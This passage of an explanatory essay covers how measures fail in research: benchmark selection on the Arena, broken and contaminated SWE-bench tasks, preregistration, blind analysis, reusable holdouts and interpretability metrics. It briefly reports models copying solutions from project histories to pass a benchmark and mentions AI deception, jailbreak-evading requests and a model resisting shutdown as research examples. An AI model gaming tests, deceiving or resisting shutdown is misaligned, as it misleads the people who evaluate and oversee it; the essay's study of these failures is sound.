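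Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the difference was well within chance. With margins that wide, even 27 identical copies would produce a best score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that difference may have been real. The likely gain in practice is uncertain. The paper estimates it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 versions.

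Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score, with no option to withdraw one, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A researcher can follow the first recommendation in her own work by reporting the scores of all her variants, not just the best one.

They also showed that new questions from the same source can fail to reveal how narrow an improvement is. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena conversations and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions that resembles the Arena's. Increasing the share of Arena data in training from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Because the model had improved at Arena-style questions, only a different kind of test could show that the improvement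 was narrow.

### Lucky scores, leaked answers and broken questions

People often describe a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) as "overfitted" or "gamed" when it has any of several separate problems, which need different checks.

| Fault | Effect on the score | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: the researcher keeps the version with the best score | Too high | Test the winner on new questions of the same kind |
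| Contamination: the model met the questions or answers in training | Too high | Test it on questions written after its training |
| Faulty items: the test rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Too low or too high | Read the questions and the marking |

A fresh test set from the same source would contain the same kinds of faulty items. These items are not a Goodhart effect, since they were there before anyone optimised, but they matter more as scores rise. A few broken questions hardly affect the ranking when models solve half of a test, but when scores are near the top, they may be most of the questions that models still get wrong.

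SWE-bench Verified had reached that stage by early 2026. It has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its code changes pass a set of automatic tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions.

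OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty ones come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution can pass their tests, an honest model can score at most about 84%, so a score of 80.9% leaves almost no room to tell better models apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation, separately estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were invalid. It noted that the figure depends on how strictly one judges, and that passing the tests doesn't prove a solution is free of new bugs.

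OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. It also says that SWE-bench Verified had suffered from both contamination and poor design. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. A programmer who checked every task estimated in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15–24% were unsolvable. Some tests required solutions to use class names from the original code that the task never mentioned.

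According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the best models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the flawed 30% of tasks rejected every honest solution, the highest honest score would be 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so wrong solutions can pass. Human reviewers flagged 9.4% of tasks for this, while the AI agents that helped with the audit flagged 4.1%. Models could also have known the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

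OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that models often failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that lower the score. A researcher creates the same bias when she looks for bugs after a disappointing result but accepts a good one without checking. She can correct for this by reading, say, 20 passes and 20 failures chosen at random.

### Writing the analysis down first

The easiest precaution is to disclose every choice. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to decide in advance when they will stop collecting data, to list every variable and condition, and to report results with and without any excluded data or statistical adjustments. If the Beatles study had followed these rules, readers would have seen that its result depended on adjusting for the fathers' ages. Simmons and colleagues considered a stricter significance threshold instead, but rejected it because nobody can tell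 how many such choices contributed to a given result.

Preregistration takes away the researcher's freedom to choose after seeing the data, which disclosure leaves intact. She writes down her hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and analysis, and deposits the plan somewhere that records the date. In Gelman and Loken's notation, she fixes φ before she sees y. If she later departs from the plan, readers can see where. The plan has to be specific, because "We will remove outliers" still allows every rule for reaction times that Simmons and colleagues found.

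Gelman and Loken doubt that they could use preregistration for most of their own work, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data and they often study elections and opinion polls whose results they already know. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend exploring freely first and then repeating the study with a fixed plan. They give the example of Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. That first result, which may have been lucky, implied that a repeat with a large new sample had a better than 99% chance of success, but the repeat failed, with a p-value of 0.59.

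A registered report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan before the researcher collects any data and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A low p-value then doesn't improve her chance of publication. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

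Ordinary research could hardly reach 96% honestly. If a share π of hypotheses is true and studies detect true effects with probability w, the share of positive results should be

πw + 0.05(1 − π)

Even if studies never missed a true effect (w = 1), about 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true. But the gap between 96% and 44% doesn't measure how much preregistration helps. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies that someone had reason to doubt, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, so fewer of their hypotheses may be true. Some of the gap also comes from researchers leaving negative results unpublished in ordinary research, not from how they analyse their data. Researchers who choose registered reports may also be unusually careful anyway.

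The format requires the researcher to wait for reviewers before she can start. It suits a planned experiment better than a project in which she chooses each day's work based on the previous day's results.

### Hiding the answer during the analysis

Physicists often need to study their data closely before deciding how to analyse them. Blind analysis lets them do this by hiding the number they might be tempted to influence. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, a result that depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured it only after finishing the rest of the work. Until then he couldn't tell whether a correction moved his answer towards or away from the accepted value.

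Physicists now usually have a program add a secret constant to the result. They look for errors and settle every correction while the constant is in place, then remove it and publish what they get. In a search for a new particle, they may instead hide the part of the data where the particle would appear until they have settled their rules for selecting events.

Without blinding, a physicist tends to look for mistakes when her result disagrees with earlier ones and to stop looking when it agrees. With blinding, she can still make mistakes, but whether she finds them no longer depends on whether she likes the answer. Blinding also allows for surprises in the data that a preregistered plan would not have foreseen.

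The method also works outside physics. The researcher whose program crashed on ten documents had to decide whether to leave them out. If a colleague renames her variants A and B and hides which is the new one, she has to make that decision without knowing whether it favours the new one.

Blinding makes some checks impossible, because the researcher has to see a result to notice that it is absurd. If she finds a real bug after removing the blind, she should fix it and report the results from before and after the fix. Blinding is also easy to undo by accident, since she may recognise the new variant from its style or from how long it takes to run.

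### Sealed and reusable test sets

A researcher can apply the same idea to a score by sealing a test set. This is like the hidden test described earlier for students and AI agents, except that she hides the data from herself and opens the set only once, after making all her choices. She can ask a colleague to keep the answers so that she isn't tempted to look early.

A researcher who seals 500 of her 2,000 labelled documents as a test set has a quarter less data to work with, and can still measure an accuracy of 90% only to within about 2.6 points either way. The organisers of a particle physics contest faced the same choice when they released their dataset afterwards. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) recounts that they hesitated but published all 818,238 events, of which contestants had been given 250,000 for training. This gave later users far more data but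 left them without an independent check for overfitting.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that once information from a test set has reached the person building the model, the set can never strictly be a true test set again. The textbook advises anyone running a series of contests to keep several test sets and, after each round, to use the old one only for tuning. Similarly, a researcher who opens her sealed test set, dislikes the score and goes back to improve the program should use that set only for tuning and report a score from a set she hasn't touched.

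Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to consult a test set many times. The researcher never sees it. She puts each question, such as how accurate a certain variant is, to a program that works out the answer on both her training data and the hidden data:

- If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training answer, and she learns almost nothing about the hidden data.
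- If they differ by more, it returns the hidden answer with a little random noise added.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 points and a variant scores 84% on the training data. If it scores 82% on the hidden data, she sees 84%. If it scores 75%, she sees a noisy score such as 75.4% and knows that she has overfitted. She learns about the hidden data mainly when a result reveals overfitting, so she can test a great many variants as long as few of them overfit. After a set number of such results, she has to stop using the hidden data.

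Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training and the hidden data, and combined 500 of them. The combination scored about 63% on the hidden data with ordinary reuse, although its true accuracy was 50%. The new method kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

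In exchange, she can no longer see small differences. With a threshold of 3 points, she can't use the hidden data to confirm an improvement of 1 point. The mathematical guarantees also require large datasets. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler scheme in the same year, called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Someone with a few hundred documents can imitate it by giving them to a colleague who will say only whether a new version is clearly better than the last. The colleague's answers will still leak some information about the documents, but far less than exact scores would.

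## Noticing the failure during a project

A researcher preregisters her analysis before a project and opens a sealed test set at the end. In the months between, she has to notice for herself that her measure may no longer track her goal, usually while she is pleased with a rising score. Some signs should prompt her to run one of the tests described earlier, and she can adopt habits that make those signs easier to notice.

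### Warning signs

Any of these signs can appear while the measure still works, so seeing one is a reason to run a test but doesn't prove that the measure has failed.

Sometimes a researcher's score goes up but she can't explain anything new. After a real improvement, she can usually say what got better, for example that the program used to misread double negatives and now handles them. If she can only report that accuracy went from 79% to 81%, the gain may be luck or a shortcut. On a test of 400 examples, that rise is a net gain of eight, and she has time to read every example whose result changed. Suppose 20 went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. If each change had been a coin toss, the net change would typically be about √32, or between 5 and 6, so a gain of eight could easily be luck. The gain is more likely to be real if the 20 newly correct examples have something in common.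 Large models do sometimes improve for reasons nobody understands, so she shouldn't discard a gain just because she can't explain it.

She may also be checking good results less than bad ones. She looks for a bug after a low score but records a high one and moves on. Suppose her code contains ten bugs that each raise the score by a point and ten that each lower it by a point. If she finds half of those that lower it and none of the others, her score ends up five points too high. People also check a story less when it supports their point. *Stop Goodharting Yourself*, by the student blogger romansattic, illustrates Goodhart's law with Charles Dickens, who supposedly padded his sentences because his publisher paid him by the word. The story fits the law so well that few people would think to check it, but a reader replied that it is a myth and that Dickens was paid by the instalment.

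Another sign is that a researcher keeps putting off a plot or measurement, perhaps because she already suspects what it would show. Often it is a comparison with a very simple method, such as guessing from the length of a text. She may be putting it off only because it takes too long, which she can check by asking whether she still runs other tests that take just as long.

Keeping a change when nobody can explain how it serves the goal suggests causal Goodhart. She can write a sentence beginning "This should help because" beside each change she keeps. A good explanation isn't enough, since the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats had one too, so she should also use it to predict something other than the overall score. For example, if a change helps because the program now handles negation, errors should fall in sentences that contain "not" and stay about the same elsewhere.

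Finally, she may be unable to state her goal without naming the metric. She can test this by trying to describe the project to a friend without using a number, the name of a benchmark or the word "score". For example, she could say "I want to know which faulty arguments a program can catch" instead of "I want to reach 85%". If she can't, she may be surrogating, which means treating the metric as the goal. In romansattic's example, chemistry students hear that they need laboratory experience to get a good job. They think this means they need the word "lab" on their CVs, so they put in the required five to ten hours a week and don't try to get better at the work. Sometimes the metric is the goal, as in a contest with a prize for the highest score.

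### Why resolving to be sceptical is not enough

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly on the inner workings of language models, considers truth-seeking one of the main attitudes a researcher needs. He thinks most people agree with this too easily. In his view, not being sceptical enough "just feels like doing research". He thinks trying harder to be sceptical is fairly ineffective, and recommends building specific checks into the work. He roughly estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that its authors didn't test.

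Researchers need to be sceptical in different ways at different stages of a project. Nanda thinks it does little harm for a researcher exploring a new problem to believe something false for a while, as long as she keeps getting varied information and tries to disprove her ideas quickly. The greater danger is becoming attached to one or two explanations, so he suggests giving most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet".

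Once a researcher has a definite hypothesis, she should compare how likely each result was if the hypothesis is true with how likely it was under a rival explanation. Suppose a five-point rise would appear 60% of the time if her method works, and 50% of the time if she has only picked the luckiest of many variants. Seeing the rise multiplies the odds that the method works by only 1.2. A test on new examples would distinguish between the two explanations much better.

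When she writes up the work, she may be tempted to choose the story that looks best. Nanda warns that people who aim for a conference paper from the start may choose questions because they look good and evidence because reviewers will like it. They are then using acceptance as the measure of their research. He thinks exaggeration doesn't even work, because the experienced researchers authors most want to impress are the hardest to fool.

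Nanda's advice comes from experience in a field where experiments are quick, and he says it may not suit everyone. He tells researchers to ask often whether they are getting enough information per unit of time. This is a sensible question, but information has no obvious unit, so a researcher who answers it by counting experiments per day is using a new proxy.

### Habits to copy

Before starting, the researcher can spend half an hour writing a page that contains:

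- the goal, in a sentence or two that name no metric
- the measure, and why a higher score should mean more of the goal
- the failure she expects, by completing the sentence "If the score goes up and I have gained nothing, it will be because"
- a result that would make her stop trusting the measure.

This page leaves her free to change her analysis, unlike a preregistration. If the goal changes, she adds the new version with the date and keeps the old one, so that she can see whether the goal has drifted towards whatever scores well on the measure. Nanda suggests writing goals for the whole project, the next few weeks and the next few days. Metrics usually belong in the shortest-term goals. "Raise accuracy by two points" may be a reasonable aim for a week if she can say how it serves the aim for the year.

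She should also count the variants she tries. A variant is anything she could have kept or dropped based on the score she saw, including a repeat with a different random seed, a new data-cleaning rule and a run she abandoned halfway. People forget their failures, so she should log runs automatically. The simplest method is a script that adds a line to a file after every run, with the date, the change and the score. She then adds whether she kept the change and why.

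The count tells her how much luck to expect. Suppose all her variants have a true accuracy of 80% and she tests them on 400 examples, so that each score has a standard error of 2 points. If their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by these amounts on average:

| Variants tried | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 60 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |

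A rough count of variants is good enough, because the overestimate grows slowly as the number of variants rises. A researcher who remembers only 20 of her 60 variants will misjudge the overestimate by about one point, but if she counts only the version she published, she will expect no overestimate. Nanda also recommends keeping a document of highlights, which makes it easier to see connections between interesting results. That document holds only the striking results, so the researcher also needs the full list of variants.

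Reading raw examples takes a researcher about 20 minutes a week. She has a program pick ten outputs at random from those scored as successes and ten from those scored as failures. She judges each one herself before looking at its score, and writes a line about any disagreement. Random sampling matters because people who scroll through results tend to stop at the interesting ones. Nanda also advises random sampling when testing a hypothesis on individual cases.

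The fixed schedule also matters, because otherwise the researcher will mostly read examples after a bad result. If one success in ten is spurious, a sample of ten successes has a 65% chance of including at least one spurious case. Reading ten a week raises that chance to more than 98% after four weeks. If a fault affects only one success in a hundred, the chance of seeing it in those four weeks is about 33%, so reading won't reliably reveal rare problems.

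The next habit is a review with someone outside the project. She chooses the person and the date at the start, because "I'll show it to someone when it's ready" usually means after she has stopped wanting criticism. The reviewer should know enough to follow the work and have no share in the credit. A few days beforehand, she sends her opening page, the list of variants and 20 random outputs without their scores. The reviewer can then ask her:

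- What is the goal, without the metric?
- What is the most boring explanation for your best result?
- Which plot have you not made?
- Which result would you be sorriest to lose, and how did you check it?

The reviewer picks one more check for her to run before they meet again. Between meetings she can ask herself some of the same questions. Nanda recommends stepping back at least once a day to check priorities, and reflecting for longer each week on progress, mistakes and what she may be missing. He also suggests asking a language model for alternative explanations, because it takes almost no effort.

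Reviews can do harm if they turn into a demand for visible progress. Some problems need months of work before there is anything to show, and a researcher who reconsiders her direction every week may never finish one. She should therefore use the review to check whether the measure still tracks the goal, not to judge her pace. Nanda makes the related point that some people stay too long on a bad idea and others can't commit to any idea, so they need opposite advice.

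Finally, when a researcher gets a good result, she can take a minute to imagine that a rival has announced the same gain with the same evidence, and write down what she would need to see before believing it. She might want results on new data, the number of variants the rival tried, or a comparison with a simple method. She then gathers that evidence for her own result. When a result is disappointing and she has an excuse for it, she can ask whether she would accept the same excuse from a rival.

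### If-then plans

These habits help only if she carries them out. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, and found that a change in intention of 0.66 standard deviations led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36 standard deviations.

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to the situation in which a person means to take it. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, gives the example of someone who wants to finish a writing project and plans to continue with the manuscript whenever she sits down at her computer. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, require a cue that the person can perceive, a response that she can carry out directly and a clear link between them.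 "If I start to fool myself, then I will be more careful" has neither a usable cue nor a definite response. These plans have both:

- If a score beats my previous best, then I will read ten examples whose result changed before I write the score down.
- If I type "accuracy" in my weekly notes, then I will add a sentence about the goal that contains no number.
- If I decide to leave out some data, then I will run the analysis with and without them.

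The best-known evidence is Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). Across 94 tests with more than 8,000 people, those who made if-then plans did better at reaching their goals by d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that most of the tests compared planners with people who already had the same goal, so the benefit came from the plan and not from having a goal.

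Later estimates are smaller. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for different kinds of outcome. The effects were larger when plans had the if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. One correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, reduced the overall figure to 0.15, which means that the average planner does better than only about 56% of people without a plan. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026), a registered report, found an effect of 0.31, but the studies it combined varied widely.

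The size of an effect can also depend on how researchers measure the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review of health behaviour, in which the effects of planning ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. In the trials that Melum and Martiny-Huenger combined, planners reported eating about 0.3 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, but researchers did not verify these reports.

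Large field trials have had modest results. The Behavioral Scientist describes one with 287,228 American voters. Phone calls that prompted people to plan their trip to the polls raised turnout from 42.9% to 43.8%, although many of the people called never answered. In another trial, 877 members of a private gym either chose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks or wrote down their past visits. Planning made no difference, even though most members believed it helps. The gym trial is a weaker test of strict if-then plans because a day and a time are not a perceivable cue in Melum and Martiny-Huenger's sense.

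*Planning and the Implementation of Goals* describes an experiment with a small result about noticing that may be the most relevant one for a researcher. People looking for simple figures hidden inside larger ones were better at detecting a figure if they had named it in the "if" part of a plan. A researcher who has named a sudden jump in the score as her cue may likewise be more alert to one. But a jump is much easier to see than a hidden figure, and her difficulty is more often in wanting to act on it.

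None of these studies tested whether if-then plans help researchers catch Goodhart effects. The plans also work just as well when the measure is bad. "If I finish lunch, then I will read a paper" could help the reader of papers reach forty a week without understanding any more than before.

### Explaining decisions to someone who will read the explanation

Jeremiah Bentley's experiment on written explanations, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, comes closer to testing one of the habits. Experienced chess players looked at positions from games and bet on which side would win. They also saw the material count, a simple tally of the pieces left on the board. A chess program's evaluation, which also accounts for where the pieces are, predicts the winner better. In two of the games the program's evaluations were almost equal, at 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and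 0. A player who understood both positions should have bet about the same on each.

Bentley measured a player's bias by how much more they bet on games where one side was ahead in material than on games where it was ahead in position. The players bet for themselves, then on behalf of a boss, then for themselves again. The boss saw the material counts and the bets but not the boards, and divided a bonus among four players. All the players wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only some knew the boss would read the explanations.

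The players without a reader became more biased towards material when they bet for the boss, and stayed biased after the boss left. The players with a reader bet much as they had at the start. Since both groups wrote explanations, writing alone didn't prevent the bias. A researcher who records her reasons in a private file may therefore gain less than one who sends them to a colleague.

The comparison with research has a weak point. Players without a reader had a reason to follow the material count, because the boss had nothing else to judge them by, and adding a reader removed that reason. The result applies fairly directly to a student whose supervisor sees only his accuracy figures, but less clearly to a researcher who answers to nobody, since she had no boss to please. The experiment also tested whether explanations prevent bias, not whether a reviewer notices it later. It has no bearing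 on counting variants, reading raw examples or imagining a rival.

### Which test to run

Once a sign has made her suspicious, the researcher needs a test that fits the kind of failure she suspects.

| Type | What she might notice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner came from many variants and is barely ahead of the next few | Score it again on new examples, and compare the drop with the one she expected |
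| Extremal | The score keeps rising, but the outputs look unlike any she checked at the start | Measure the goal separately at several levels of optimisation, and look for a peak |
| Causal | A change raised the score, and nobody can say how it serves the goal | Run the measure where the goal is absent or unchanged |
| Adversarial | A student, contractor or AI agent reports a sudden gain without showing where it came from | Score the work on data they have never had access to, and read the work itself |

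If she can't tell which type she is dealing with, scoring the winner on new examples is a good start, because it usually takes little effort and she can predict the result. Passing that test doesn't rule out the other types.

### A worked project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a program can recognise faulty reasoning in answers to physics questions. She collects answers from a student forum, half of them sound and half faulty, so guessing would score 50%. Her program combines about a hundred features describing each answer's wording, length and formatting. On her opening page she writes that the measure is accuracy on the 400 development examples she uses to compare variants of the program. She expects that the program may fail by learning to reward tidiness, because strong students write longer and tidier answers.

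The program starts at 71%. She lists 60 variants in advance, each with a different combination of features and settings, and tests them over five weeks. The best scores 84%.

She hesitates because she can't name a kind of faulty reasoning that the winner catches and the original misses. In her weekly reading, she has also noticed several long, neatly laid out answers that the program accepted even though the physics was wrong. She runs the two tests she would have asked for if a rival had announced a gain of 13 points, one on new answers and one with the wording removed.

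On 400 new answers from the same forum, the winner scores 78%, a drop of 6 points. Selecting the best of 60 variants could explain at most about 4.6 points of this on average (2.3 standard errors of 2 points each, as given above). Real variants differ in quality and tend to fail on the same examples, so luck inflates the winner's score less. This maximum applies because she listed the variants beforehand. If she had built each one on the last winner, small lucky gains could have added up to more.

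Her list of scores gives a better estimate. The 60 scores average 77% and have a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. Chance accounts for about 4.4 of that variance, so λ, the share of a lead that is real, is about 4.6/9, or 0.51. She should have expected the winner to score about 77 + 0.51 × 7, or 80.6%, on new answers. The actual score of 78% is 2.6 points lower, but a result would typically miss the forecast by about 2.5 points. Selection and chance are enough to explain the drop. If she had stopped here, she would have reported 78% and thought the drop was fully explained.

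For the other test, she sets every wording feature to its average value, so that only length and formatting distinguish one answer from another. The program scores 74% on the same 400 new answers, even though it has no information about what they say and so can't be judging the physics. That is 24 points better than guessing, compared with 28 when it had all the features, so most of its success could come from tidiness alone. She couldn't have learned this from the new answers alone, because strong students on that forum write tidy answers in the new sample too.

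The wording may contribute more than the 4 points that the 74% suggests, because the program might reach many of the same verdicts from the wording alone. She can check by keeping the wording and setting length and formatting to their averages. A score of 76% would mean that the wording alone carries nearly as much information as all three together, and a score of 55% would mean that the program depends almost entirely on length and formatting.

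She also doesn't know whether her search caused the problem. To find out, she needs to run the original program on length and formatting alone. If it scores close to its original 71%, the measure was poor from the start because the program was already judging tidiness. If it scores 55%, her search favoured variants that rely on tidiness, which is a Goodhart effect. It would count as regressional, because she only selected among variants and tidiness was a lasting error in the score. If she had seen that formatting features raised the score and then added more of them, the effect would have been causal.

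The size of the real improvement is also uncertain. The winner's 78% is 7 points above the original's 71%, but the two figures come from different sets of 400 answers, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Testing the original program on the new answers would give a fairer comparison.

To get closer to her goal, she could collect pairs of answers with the same length and formatting, one sound and one faulty. A program that judges only tidiness would give both answers in a pair the same verdict and get half of them right. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the wording or from luck. She would then need to read the pairs the program got right, because it could have learned to count a word, such as "obviously", that faulty answers might use more often.

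## Whether to keep, repair or drop a measure

The researcher with the physics program now knows that length and formatting alone can score 74%, and she has to decide what to do about her measure. Dropping a useful measure means losing its feedback, while keeping a bad one may mean spending months improving the wrong thing.

### How suspicious to be

Some people think every project drifts towards its metric by default, because people follow whatever reward is closest. On this view, anyone who tries to raise a number without giving it her full attention will start to treat the number as the goal, however clever or honest she is. One person who thinks this was helping a mentor with a problem. The mentor agreed to snap her fingers at each helpful remark, and the helper immediately felt drawn to earning snaps instead of solving the problem.

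The story shows that even a small reward can be enough, but it is one anecdote, and the helper noticed straight away, so it doesn't show how often a measure misleads a researcher for long enough to matter. The usual advice is to pause now and then and ask whether the work still serves its purpose. To answer that, the researcher needs evidence about the purpose, which often means another measurement.

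That need for evidence is the main argument for proxies. A researcher without a measure can drift just as far, because she judges the work by how interesting or elegant it feels and may never get a result that contradicts her. With a proxy, she can at least get a bad score, which gives her a reason to re-examine the work.

People who disagree about how often measures fail can still agree on quick checks. Suppose a check takes half a day, and a bad measure would otherwise waste a month (20 working days). The check is worth running if the chance that the measure has failed is above 1 in 40, or above 1 in 20 if the check catches only half of all failures. Someone who thinks most measures fail and someone who thinks one in ten does should both run it. Dropping a measure sets a researcher back much more than a check does, so she needs evidence about her own measure to justify it, not just a general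 belief that measures drift.

### A year of better scores at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to completely reverse-engineer the inner workings of language models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a change of direction, partly because of its experience with its own measures.

The team had spent much of 2024 on the sparse autoencoders described earlier. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how few components they needed. New designs improved on both measures at once. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but it seemed out of reach, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda called these "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he hadn't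 learned much in the first half of 2024.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more when they asked what autoencoders were useful for. They looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and on which autoencoders might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They expected a probe built from a few autoencoder components not to depend on accidental features of its training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

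Instead, ordinary probes, which used all of the model's numbers at that point, were nearly perfect even on requests that came from new sources and used new tricks to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A probe using a single autoencoder component couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that formatting differences in its data gave away which requests were harmful.

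Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods did not improve results across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, even when examples were scarce or mislabelled. In one comparison, autoencoders outperformed the standard method on 2.2% of tasks, and on 19.6% when they could combine information from a whole text. The share fell to 8.7% when the standard method could use the whole text too. Newer autoencoder designs had better reconstruction scores but were not significantly better at these tasks.

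Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent. The results also don't establish a Goodhart effect, because nobody had shown that lower reconstruction error went with a more useful autoencoder. The measure may have been poor all along, like the interpretability score that couldn't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### The replacement and its rules

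The Google DeepMind team now pairs each goal, which it calls a North Star, with a proxy task that it can test on today's models. It considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researcher that she had moved closer to the goal. Reconstruction error doesn't meet this standard, and a task that does can still mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

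A researcher may still explore without a task, but only for a fixed time. The team aims for two weeks, during which she asks herself every few days what the main idea is. At the end she looks for a task that would confirm her findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If she can't find one, she can set one more period with its own time limit. After that she should move on. The team is less strict in its replies to objections, where it says she may continue if she is making progress and deliberately chooses to. It also accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer periods.

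The confirming evidence should make sense to someone who doesn't already believe in the method. The claim that a component seems to represent being tested is weak evidence, because it assumes the method works. Showing that the model behaves differently when the component is added is stronger.

### What critics replied

Several critics objected that such rules would exclude the most important discoveries. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo, who improved the Dutch spyglass in 1609 and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators doubled his salary. He then turned the telescope to the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. When a reader pointed out that Galileo was pursuing a serious question about the solar system, Bau agreed and added this context.

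The story also supports the other side. Once distant ships came closer, people could check what Galileo had seen through his telescope, so he had good reason to trust it before he looked at things nobody could check. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post used Newton and Darwin to make a similar case, since neither could have predicted how his theory would change the world. But these examples all come from people who succeeded, and they leave out those who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to do it, but thinks too many already do.

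*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply from a researcher at OpenAI, argues that the older goal of full understanding does have feedback. One test is to replace part of a model's activity with what a written explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. The strictest tests of this kind give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. A measure can therefore be too close to the goal to be useful, because a test on which everything scores zero can't show which of two ideas is better.

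In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that improving a safety metric will displace understanding models as the goal of interpretability research. Researchers who have to improve the metric compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, and projects that teach them something without improving it end. The team answers that a task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model resists being shut down can predict which small change to its instructions will stop the resistance.

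Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the change but raises the hardest objection, that the team offers no method for telling when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. The usual method is to measure the goal again, but the team's goals concern models that don't exist yet, so the team can only keep asking how the proxy might fail and try it in new settings.

Nobody has directly compared the two ways of working, so the case for the new one rests largely on the team's own experience. One counterexample is a project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" with no clear goal and only later produced a testable result. Google DeepMind attributes his group's success with this style to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

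### Matching the response to the fault

A researcher who has run the tests described earlier can choose her response by what they showed.

| What the tests showed | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's score drops on new data by about as much as luck predicts | Keep optimising, and report the lower score | Part of every further gain will be luck |
| The goal rises and then falls as she searches harder | Stop earlier | She may stop before the best option |
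| Every available measure is flawed, but in different ways | Use several | More data to collect and check |
| The measure goes up where the goal is absent or unchanged | Replace it | She can't compare old scores with new ones |
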